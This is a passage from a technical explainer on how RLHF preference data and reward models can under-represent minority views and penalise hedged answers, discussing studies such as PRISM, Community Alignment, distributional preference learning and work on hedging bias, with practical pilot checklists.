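Open datasets often reflect the choices of very few people. HH-RLHF, the public set in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 raters, and 28 of them supplied most of the data. If those 28 were a random sample of the public, there would be a 5% chance that none of them held a view with 10% support, and a 57% chance for a view with 2% support. Crowdworkers aren't a random sample, so the real chance of missing such views could be higher.

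Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much wider group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then used their own prompts to talk to some of 21 models. The researchers asked each person to have six conversations, including two about personal values and two about something controversial. In the first turn of each conversation, participants rated up to four answers from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

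In the United States and Britain, the researchers recruited samples of 300 people that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. PRISM's participants as a whole still skew White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. Even so, *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the PRISM data to study personalised training, notes that few other datasets have the features such work needs. PRISM is better evidence about viewpoints than about nuance, because the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for four policies and the objections to each.

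Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups of participants choose a model for everyone. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose slightly better for the population's average than representative groups of the same size, but non-White participants were worse off.

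Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so a developer can see how their opinions divide. Recruiting raters was difficult even at $28 to $90 an hour. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. All raters also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the explanations had to be too.

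### Quotas, weights and lotteries

Two common ways to correct a skewed pool of raters are quotas, which fix how many raters come from each group, and reweighting, which keeps everyone but counts some people's choices more. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but 4% of the raters, each older rater gets a weight of five. Reweighting is cheap, but forty older raters with a weight of five are still forty people, and their careless clicks also count five times. Reweighting can't represent a group that has no raters.

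Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried both approaches on PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The researchers set quotas from US population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. With a tolerance of 10% on each quota, the largest panel they could form from 1,394 raters had 145 members. An algorithm then set up a lottery over the possible panels that made the smallest of any rater's chances of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

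In the "hard panel" version, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. In the "soft panel" version, they trained on everyone's choices and weighted each rater by the chance of being drawn. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i(\theta)\Big]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

where $S$ is the panel drawn, $k$ is its size (145), $n$ is the size of the pool (1,394) and $p_i$ is rater $i$'s chance of selection. $L_i(\theta)$ is the average training loss on that rater's comparisons for a model with parameters $\theta$, so somebody who made 200 comparisons has no more influence than an equally weighted rater who made 20. The left side is the hard panel's loss averaged over all possible draws, and the right side is the soft panel's loss.

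The researchers used DPO to train separate Llama models on preferences from the hard panel, the soft panel, the full pool, and 230 raters whom PRISM labels as representative of the United States. They tested the models with a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults helped write by proposing and voting on rules. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions per clause and ranked the models' answers to all 3,000, five times each. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the hard panel beat the one trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons and the one trained on the representative US subset in 57.6%. The soft-panel model beat the full-pool model in 52.0% (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

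Sana and colleagues credit the gains to representative raters. The soft panel tests this more cleanly because it used the same 57,750 preference pairs as the full pool, and its gain was small. The hard panel had only 5,737 pairs. Since all models trained for the same number of steps, the hard-panel model saw each pair about 20 times, compared with 12 times for the US subset and twice for the other two. The final ranking follows the same order. When the researchers shortened training on the two smaller sets so that all the models changed by a similar amount, the ranking held but the gaps shrank. Training on a random panel of 145 raters would show how much of the gain came from the quotas, but the researchers don't report doing this.

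Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US part of PRISM, so most of the raters used to match American demographics were from elsewhere. The test also measures agreement with principles that a representative sample of the public voted on, so a model could do well without ever mentioning tax cuts.

### What demographic quotas miss

Quotas usually apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but no women over 65. Adding quotas for combinations would fix this, but every new requirement makes a suitable panel harder to find. In PRISM, quotas on seven attributes had already limited the panel to about a tenth of the pool.

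The larger difficulty is that people of the same age, gender and ethnicity disagree about politics, as the earlier example of libertarians and socialists suggests. In Community Alignment, balancing the American raters on those three traits made the political imbalance slightly worse. Among all the American raters, 32.8% called themselves left-leaning and 16.8% right-leaning. In the balanced subset, the shares were 33.7% and 14.5%. If support for tax cuts is more common on the right, this balancing would leave that view with fewer supporters than before.

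Country quotas have a similar weakness. In the survey of 15,000 people, preferences looked much the same across countries but varied widely within each one.

A developer can ask recruits about the disputed questions and set quotas on their answers. For the inequality question, that means recruiting until about 10% of the panel favours tax cuts. People may misreport their opinions to get paid work, and nobody can ask about every topic in advance. Still, for topics named in the specification, this is a more direct check than asking about age or ethnicity.

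### What the instructions reward

Even with the right raters and answers, the wording of the task can determine which answers raters prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgement to new cases, which suits a question like "Which best fits company policy?" They may supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. Many project teams never say which role they intend.

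Community Alignment told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". This is a good way to find out what people believe, but it can work against balanced answers. In the invented satisfaction scores in the previous section, the answer with all four policies loses to "Minimum wage only" by 55% to 45% and to "Job training only" by 75% to 10% (15% are indifferent). Most people prefer an answer that mainly agrees with them. Asking raters "Which answer would be more useful to someone who hasn't decided?" might reverse those results and is closer to what the specification requires for open questions.

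A rater who can't check a claim has to go by how the answer sounds, which can count against expressed uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert raters. Telling raters to prefer "clear" or "direct" answers could make the bias worse, since a caveat makes an answer less direct even when it improves accuracy.

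Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into parts and choosing raters for each. People with subject knowledge could judge whether a claim is correct and its stated confidence justified. A representative panel could judge how to treat disputed values, and staff could judge tone. This costs more than asking raters to pick the better answer overall, but it prevents a rater's objection to job training from being recorded as a dislike of the word "probably".

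A slider lets raters show that two answers are nearly tied, but this information is easily lost when their scores are converted into preference pairs. Sana and colleagues counted the higher-scored answer in PRISM as the winner however small the difference, so scores of 71 and 70 produced the same kind of preference pair as scores of 95 and 10.

Quality control can also remove views. Developers often test raters against answers that staff have already labelled, or check how often raters agree with each other. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when raters represent a population, since a representative panel should disagree. Developers could mistake a tax-cut supporter who keeps voting against the majority for a careless worker. The repeated pairs described earlier are a safer test.

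Even filtering raters by consistency has large effects. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent responses never reflected a real preference, which is a good reason to filter. But raters who struggle with the software, as many older people did in Community Alignment, may also look inconsistent, and removing them would undo the quotas.

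### Checks to run before collection begins

A small pilot can catch most of these problems while they are still easy to fix. The thresholds below are for the economic policy assistant specified earlier.

1. Generate 200 candidate sets with the planned method and count how many contain each policy, an answer that covers all four, and a hedge on a doubtful claim. With 200 sets, a measured share of 15% is accurate to about five points. If tax cuts appear in fewer than half of the sets, request them by name. Have supporters of each policy read some of the answers to catch caricatures.
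2. Ask recruits the survey question on inequality before they rate anything. A panel of 300 should include about 30 supporters of tax cuts, and fewer than 20 would be unlikely to happen by chance. Compare politics and education with the population as well, even if the quotas don't cover them.
3. Estimate how often a supporter will see the view. In 10,000 sets, raising coverage from 15% to 60% raises the expected number from 150 to 600.
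4. Randomly assign pilot raters to two versions of the instructions and give both groups the same pairs. Include pairs in which a hedged correct answer faces a confident wrong one, and pairs in which a balanced answer faces a one-sided one. If the winners change with the wording, choose the version that matches the specification.
5. Apply the quality filters to the pilot data and list who would lose their place, by age, language and opinion. Repeat the analysis with those people included.
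6. Give some prompts to many raters, and store each rater's identity code, background and reasons with every choice. Ten randomly chosen raters include at least one tax-cut supporter only 65% of the time; 29 raters are needed to reach 95%.

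## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

Suppose the pilot's panel matches the population, the candidate sets contain every policy, and the developer has stored the rater's identity code with each choice. Ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting still doesn't use the codes and gives each answer one score for everybody.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, facts available to the rater but not to the model, and carelessness. Context is hidden only if the prompt leaves it out. If a user writes that their family can't afford tuition, the reward model can take income into account for that prompt.

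### How the fitted scores rank answers

Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ to a rater with hidden context $z$. Each rater picks the answer they value more and flips a coin if the two are equal. Across all raters, answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability $p(a,b)$, and the reward model learns only from samples of these outcomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating the others.

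The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that each answer can receive any score.

1. Fitting adjusts each score until a small change no longer improves the fit. At that point, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{c}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c}p(a,c)$$

where $c$ runs over all the candidates and an answer counts as winning half the time against itself. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets.

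2. The predicted number of wins rises with an answer's score, because $\sigma$ is an increasing function and every answer faces the same opponents.
3. An answer with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by wins.

The result is older than language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation in the first step appears in the work of the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

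The invented satisfaction scores from the section on deciding which views should survive illustrate this. If each group votes for the answer it likes better, the scores give the following results, with rewards measured relative to the answer with all four policies.

| Answer | Against minimum wage | Against job training | Against all four | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
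| Minimum wage only | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Job training only | 45% | – | 82.5% | 63.75% | 0.91 |
| All four, with reasons | 45% | 17.5% | – | 31.25% | 0 |

Most raters prefer the minimum wage answer to each of the other two, but the job training answer gets the highest reward because it beats the balanced answer, which includes all four policies, by such a wide margin. The fitted scores imply that 44% of raters prefer the minimum wage answer to the job training answer, when 55% actually do. The balanced answer gets the lowest reward, although the specification requires it for open questions.

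In this case the top answer also has the highest average satisfaction, but that isn't guaranteed. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value the first answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second answer, 90% value it at 3 and the rest at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first has by far the highest average and wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, but the second gets the highest reward because it beats the third 90% of the time. Fitting is sure to rank answers by average value under a stricter condition, roughly that people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent between answers. Random misjudgement might satisfy that condition, but disagreement over a policy that one group loves and another hates doesn't.

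Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely. If half of the minimum-wage supporters pretended to prefer the balanced answer to job training, job training's win rate would fall to 50% and the minimum wage would come first.

Real training departs from the theorem's assumptions in ways that can change how answers rank. When developers sample candidates from a model, an answer's win rate depends on how often each rival appears. If the candidates included five paraphrases of the minimum-wage answer instead of one, that answer would overtake the job-training answer even though no rater had changed their mind. A real reward model's scores also can't be set independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is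 better.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Perhaps 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else.

The paper doesn't put numbers on the gains and losses, so suppose that reading about the grant costs each high-income student 1 unit of benefit, as a minor annoyance, and gives each low-income student 10 units. The average benefit of including the information is

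$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 10=+1.2$$

Only 20% of users vote for the answer with the grant information, however, so its fitted reward relative to the answer without it is

$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx-1.39$$

The reward is negative although the average benefit is positive. The fitted reward would still be −1.39 if the low-income students gained 1,000 units each instead of 10, or if they gained only 1, which would make the average benefit −0.6. Asking students to rate each answer's value and fitting those ratings by least squares would give the right average if the ratings were honest and on a common scale.

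More comparisons or a better algorithm wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which one answer is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, the other answer is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In the second, it is worth +1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so any method that uses only the votes will treat them alike and be wrong about one of them.

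Ignoring strength of feeling does have an advantage, since catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. The college example is persuasive because a student who never hears about the grant may be unable to afford college, not simply because some students feel strongly.

### What a single reward loses

People who say that reward models "average away" minorities may mean any of three things, and each calls for different data.

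One is the loss of intensity, as in the college example. Storing the raters' incomes would show that low-income students want the grant information, but not that they gain ten times what the others lose. *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, notes that alignment datasets don't directly record how strong a preference is and that existing training objectives treat all comparisons as equally important.

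Pooling the votes also loses group identity, so the rewards don't show whether the same people lose on every question. Rater codes would reveal this if each person voted more than once. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two opposed camps, but two are.

A reward model treats a split vote as a weak preference for one answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which explanations of a split are compatible with anonymous forced choices. At least three explanations can fit an even split, and telling them apart requires extra questions.

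| Explanation of an even split | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier choice | Raters choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both answers get the same reward in all three cases. That would be reasonable if nobody had a preference, but two groups with strong, opposing preferences might each need a different answer.

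### What it keeps

With two answers and plenty of votes, the rewards preserve the size of the minority. If 60% of raters prefer the minimum wage to job training, the best-fitting rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap back to 60%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting recovers the true vote shares whenever some set of scores could produce them all. When no such set exists, as in the table of three answers above, fitting finds the closest match, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. How much probability the minority's answer loses later depends on $\beta$.

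Many developers collect several votes on a pair but train only on the majority's choice, a shortcut that removes the minority's votes. With enough raters per pair, a 60/40 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this also changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example above, the minimum wage would move from second place to first.

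Results on real data are less reassuring than the theory. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of the disputed pairs, the researchers found that length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Disputes like this have more to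 do with nuance than with minority political views.

The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models and tested whether a small reward gap was a sign of a disputed pair. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every vote instead of the majority's choice didn't help. This is probably because the theory assumes unlimited votes on the pair being scored, while a real reward model estimates the scores of new answers from a few votes on other ones. A large reward gap therefore isn't reliable evidence that people agree.

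### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the predicted chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

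where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as before. A single pair can't reveal the spread, because a small difference in means and a large spread give the same prediction. Comparisons with many rivals can. An answer that wins about 45% of the time against both excellent and poor rivals probably has a wide spread. A second version of the method gives probabilities for ten fixed score levels.

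To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]+\mathbb{E}[s_a^2]}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that the prompts and answers themselves account for. A lower value means that hidden context matters more.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Harmful requests were mostly in the harmlessness half, so the model could predict the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. With the ten-level version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

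The method detected disagreement that the researchers had deliberately created, without being given the criterion used for each pair. But a value can't be interpreted on its own, since 0.53 indicates a mixture in one version and a single criterion in the other. The method also can't separate firm disagreement from careless voting, because both widen the spread. GPT-3.5's labels matched the original ones only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion, so some of the measured spread is probably noise.

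The researchers also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. They took 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The ten-level model did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

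That rule could harm minority views if a developer applied it to every topic. In a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. An answer about tax cuts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would score −1.33, while a bland answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score −0.47. The tax-cut answer would lose because people disagree about it, despite its higher mean. Using the spread to find disputed answers is safer than using it to lower their scores.

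Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the mean-and-deviation version was also weak at detecting natural disagreement, with an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. It predicted raters' choices much less accurately than an ordinary reward model. They raised its AUROC to 0.615 and 0.582 by also training on ties and on the difference between slight and strong preferences. A different model, which predicted how raters would spread their scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, but even this model would misjudge many individual pairs.

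### Groups with opposite preferences

Two simulations from 2026 pool preferences from groups that want opposite things. One, in the position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), fits a single Bradley-Terry model to two groups with opposing preferences about five attributes. The preferences cancel out, leaving almost no reward for any attribute. The mean squared error is only 0.008 on the pooled data, but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. Checking only the pooled result would hide the problem, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups.

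Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups. One group preferred short answers, another long ones, and another technical answers of medium length. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and 80% to 85% of their choices matched their group's taste. The researchers first trained one simple reward model on all the data. They then sorted the raters into three clusters without using the true groups and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

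Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets majorities dominate minorities, but their experiment can't show this. Each group had 20 members, so none was a majority, although the results label one as such. The pooled model's 46.9% is also worse than a coin flip, which suggests it learned very little about the raters held back for testing, and a better pooled model might have narrowed the difference. The experiment does support the more modest claim that separate reward models can fit conflicting preferences better than one. The researchers didn't train a language model on any of these rewards. Separate models also need enough data from each group, and Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz report that MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off group, performs poorly when that group is a minority.

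### Finding disputed items in a dataset

A developer can look for disputed pairs before training on them. The steps below assume a dataset with rater codes and a budget for a few thousand extra votes. The thresholds are starting points, not established standards.

1. Recover the individual votes. Some public datasets contain only the majority's choice or leave out disputed pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues.
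2. Collect about 30 votes on each of several hundred pairs, chosen at random within each topic, and list the pairs on which at least a quarter of raters chose the less popular answer.
3. Show some of the pairs to the same raters again, as suggested earlier. For each topic, take the rate at which two different raters disagree and subtract the rate at which raters contradict themselves. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this difference measures lasting disagreement, as long as a rater's two choices are independent apart from their stable preferences. It is zero if all disagreement is wavering or indifference, and 50 percentage points if there are two firm camps of equal size. In a topic where two raters disagree 37% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 7% of the time, the difference is 30 points. About 400 repeated choices per topic give the second rate to within five points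 at most.
4. Show the pairs to a separate random group with a "no preference or can't say" button. If more than 15% use it, check for unclear prompts and nearly identical answers. Saravanan and colleagues used 15% as a cut-off in their simulations, where it took both repeated questions and a button of this kind to tell the cases apart reliably. They haven't tested the approach on real raters.
5. Convert the fitted rewards back into predicted vote shares and compare them with the actual votes. List every pair where they differ by more than 15 points, or where the reward model favours the answer that most raters rejected. Repeat this within groups of raters who vote alike on other questions, because opposite errors can cancel out in the total.
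6. For pairs with only one vote, train a distributional model and send the 5% with the widest spread to more raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did something similar with WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, they found 21 where models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 that were unclear.
7. Ask raters for a reason and a strength of preference on the pairs that remain, then sort the pairs by cause. Careless disagreement calls for more votes and an unclear prompt for rewriting. Where the disagreement is firm, keep all the votes together with the rater codes, and don't replace them with a single winner.

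## Testing the reward model for hidden penalties

Once a developer has fitted a reward model, it makes sense to look for unwanted penalties before any language model trains on its scores. The basic test uses pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, such as a hedge. The developer scores both answers to the same prompt, subtracts one score from the other and averages the difference over many prompts:

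$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer to prompt $x_i$ that has the feature, $y_i^{-}$ is the one that lacks it, and $n$ is the number of pairs. A negative $\Delta$ means that the reward model penalises the feature. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 2, then 400 pairs give the average to within about 0.2. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so the developer should also report how often the answer with the feature loses.

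| Feature | Answer without it | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The answer is Nouakchott." | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Nouakchott." |
| Qualification | "The minimum wage should rise, and quickly where pay is low, because a sudden rise helps workers there." | "The minimum wage should rise, but slowly where pay is low, because a sudden rise costs jobs there." |
| Minority opinion | "Raise the minimum wage, because that helps the worst-paid workers." | "Lower taxes on the wealthy, because that creates jobs for the unemployed." |

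The same person or model should write both answers in a pair, because Fein and colleagues found that scores depend partly on how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models. The prompt also shouldn't reveal the user's opinion. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models in their study favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions that they otherwise got right.

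A score gap is hard to interpret on its own because reward models use very different scales. On one benchmark, the average gap between good and bad answers was 2.8 points for one of the five models and 20.2 for another. It helps to compare the penalty with the gap between the scores the same reward model gives to a correct and a wrong answer.

The test also works on a DPO-trained model, using the implicit reward described earlier, and on an AI judge, which should be given each pair in both orders.

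### When a hedge costs more than a mistake

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models score hedged answers to about 27,000 questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Four of the models were recent and did well on public benchmarks. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on an older language model called DeBERTa.

Suppose a reward model adds $c$ points for a correct answer and subtracts $h$ points for a hedge. If $h$ is larger than $c$, a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one.

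The table shows averages over the four sets of questions. The second number in each cell is the average after the correction described below. In the first two columns, a model that always followed the required order (plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, plain wrong) would score 100%.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Accuracy lost to a hedge on the correct answer (points) |
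|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |

Before the correction, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, wrong answers usually scored higher without a hedge. The exception was the AllenAI model on a set of general knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

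The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model got the question right, although hedging makes much more sense on questions that are easy to get wrong. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer over the hedged one 99.8% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.7% of the time when it had not.

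*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had already found this bias. It scored replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 phrases that language models often produce. Plain statements had an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. It used the same DeBERTa reward model that had the smallest penalty of the five in the later study. That penalty may be small partly because the model was close to guessing on some of the questions, so its accuracy couldn't fall much. But it also preferred hedged wrong answers more often than the newer models did, so better reward models haven't brought a smaller bias against hedges.

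Zhou and colleagues then examined four preference datasets used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%), so raters seemed to dislike hedges without favouring emphasis.

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, the matching reward gap is about 0.18. The reward model's average scores for plain and hedged replies differed by 5.89, more than thirty times as much. The comparison is rough because the texts that raters judged differed in many ways besides the hedge, but it suggests that a mild preference in the data can become a strong one in the reward model.

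The raters may not have objected to the hedges themselves, since hedged answers can be worse in other ways. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. The preference datasets can't show whether this difference in accuracy explains the raters' choices, but an experiment could, by giving raters the same answer with and without a hedge.

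### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues found a cheap way to reduce the penalty without retraining the reward model. As a reward model reads an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and its last layer turns the final list into a score. The researchers recorded this list for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted the plain average from the hedged one. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that points from plain answers towards hedged ones. For a new answer with activations $a$, they compute

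$$a'=a-\alpha\,(p^{\top}a)\,p$$

and score $a'$ instead of $a$. The term $p^{\top}a$ measures how far the activations extend in the hedging direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. At $\alpha=1$, nothing remains.

The correction almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy from a hedge. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, averaged 70.1% both before and after the correction. The correction also affected answers unlike those the researchers had used to find the direction. In 257 cases on RewardBench2, it changed which answer the reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

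A classifier test helps explain why removing one direction is enough. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell hedged answers from plain ones by their activations, and its AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00. After they removed a single direction, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. The same approach failed for agreement with users, because it couldn't reliably reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones.

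Even for hedges, the correction doesn't produce the required order. A hedged wrong answer should always score higher than a plain wrong one, but in the corrected models it did so only 46% to 70% of the time, which is closer to chance than to 100%. The corrected scores do depend more on the difficulty of the question. On MMLU, the corrected Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer higher 69.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 49.7% when it hadn't.

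Removing a direction can also delete useful information. In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues attached the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how closely the label with the highest reward matched the reward model's success on the question. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B kept its original correlation, so a developer has to tune $\alpha$ for each model.

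The correction also affects the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. With $\beta$ unchanged, training would then push the policy less strongly towards good answers, so the developer should choose $\beta$ again after the correction.

The researchers also used a single phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", both to find the direction and to test the correction. They didn't check whether the correction works for "probably" or "the evidence is mixed". And they didn't train a language model on the corrected scores, so we don't know whether one would learn to hedge in the right places.

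### Whose opinions score highest

Opinions have no correct answer to serve as a standard, but surveys show how many people hold each one. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The method scores every option $c$ for a question $q$ and turns the rewards into shares:

$$s(c)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

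where $c'$ runs over all the options. Yang then calculates how far those shares would have to move along the answer scale to match a group's answers, divides by the largest possible distance, and subtracts the result from 1. A perfect match therefore scores 1. The final measure is the average over all questions.

A reward model can score high on this measure even if it leaves out a minority's answer. For example, when asked about taxes on the wealthy, 10% of a group might say "lower", 30% "the same" and 60% "higher". If the reward model's shares were 0%, 40% and 60%, matching the group would mean moving 10% of the answers by one step out of a possible two, so the score would be 0.95.

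On the PRISM data, whose options have no natural order, Yang used a different distance measure. The match with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending mostly on the reward model. The ranking of groups by how well they matched varied less between models. On the American surveys, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67, with 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.3 among ethnic groups. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

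Some of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model that barely distinguishes the options spreads its shares almost evenly, so it will best match groups whose answers are divided. People with extreme views probably answer more alike, so they would be a poor match even if the reward model had no political leaning. Comparing each reward model with a version that gives every option the same reward would show how much of the pattern remains once this effect is removed.

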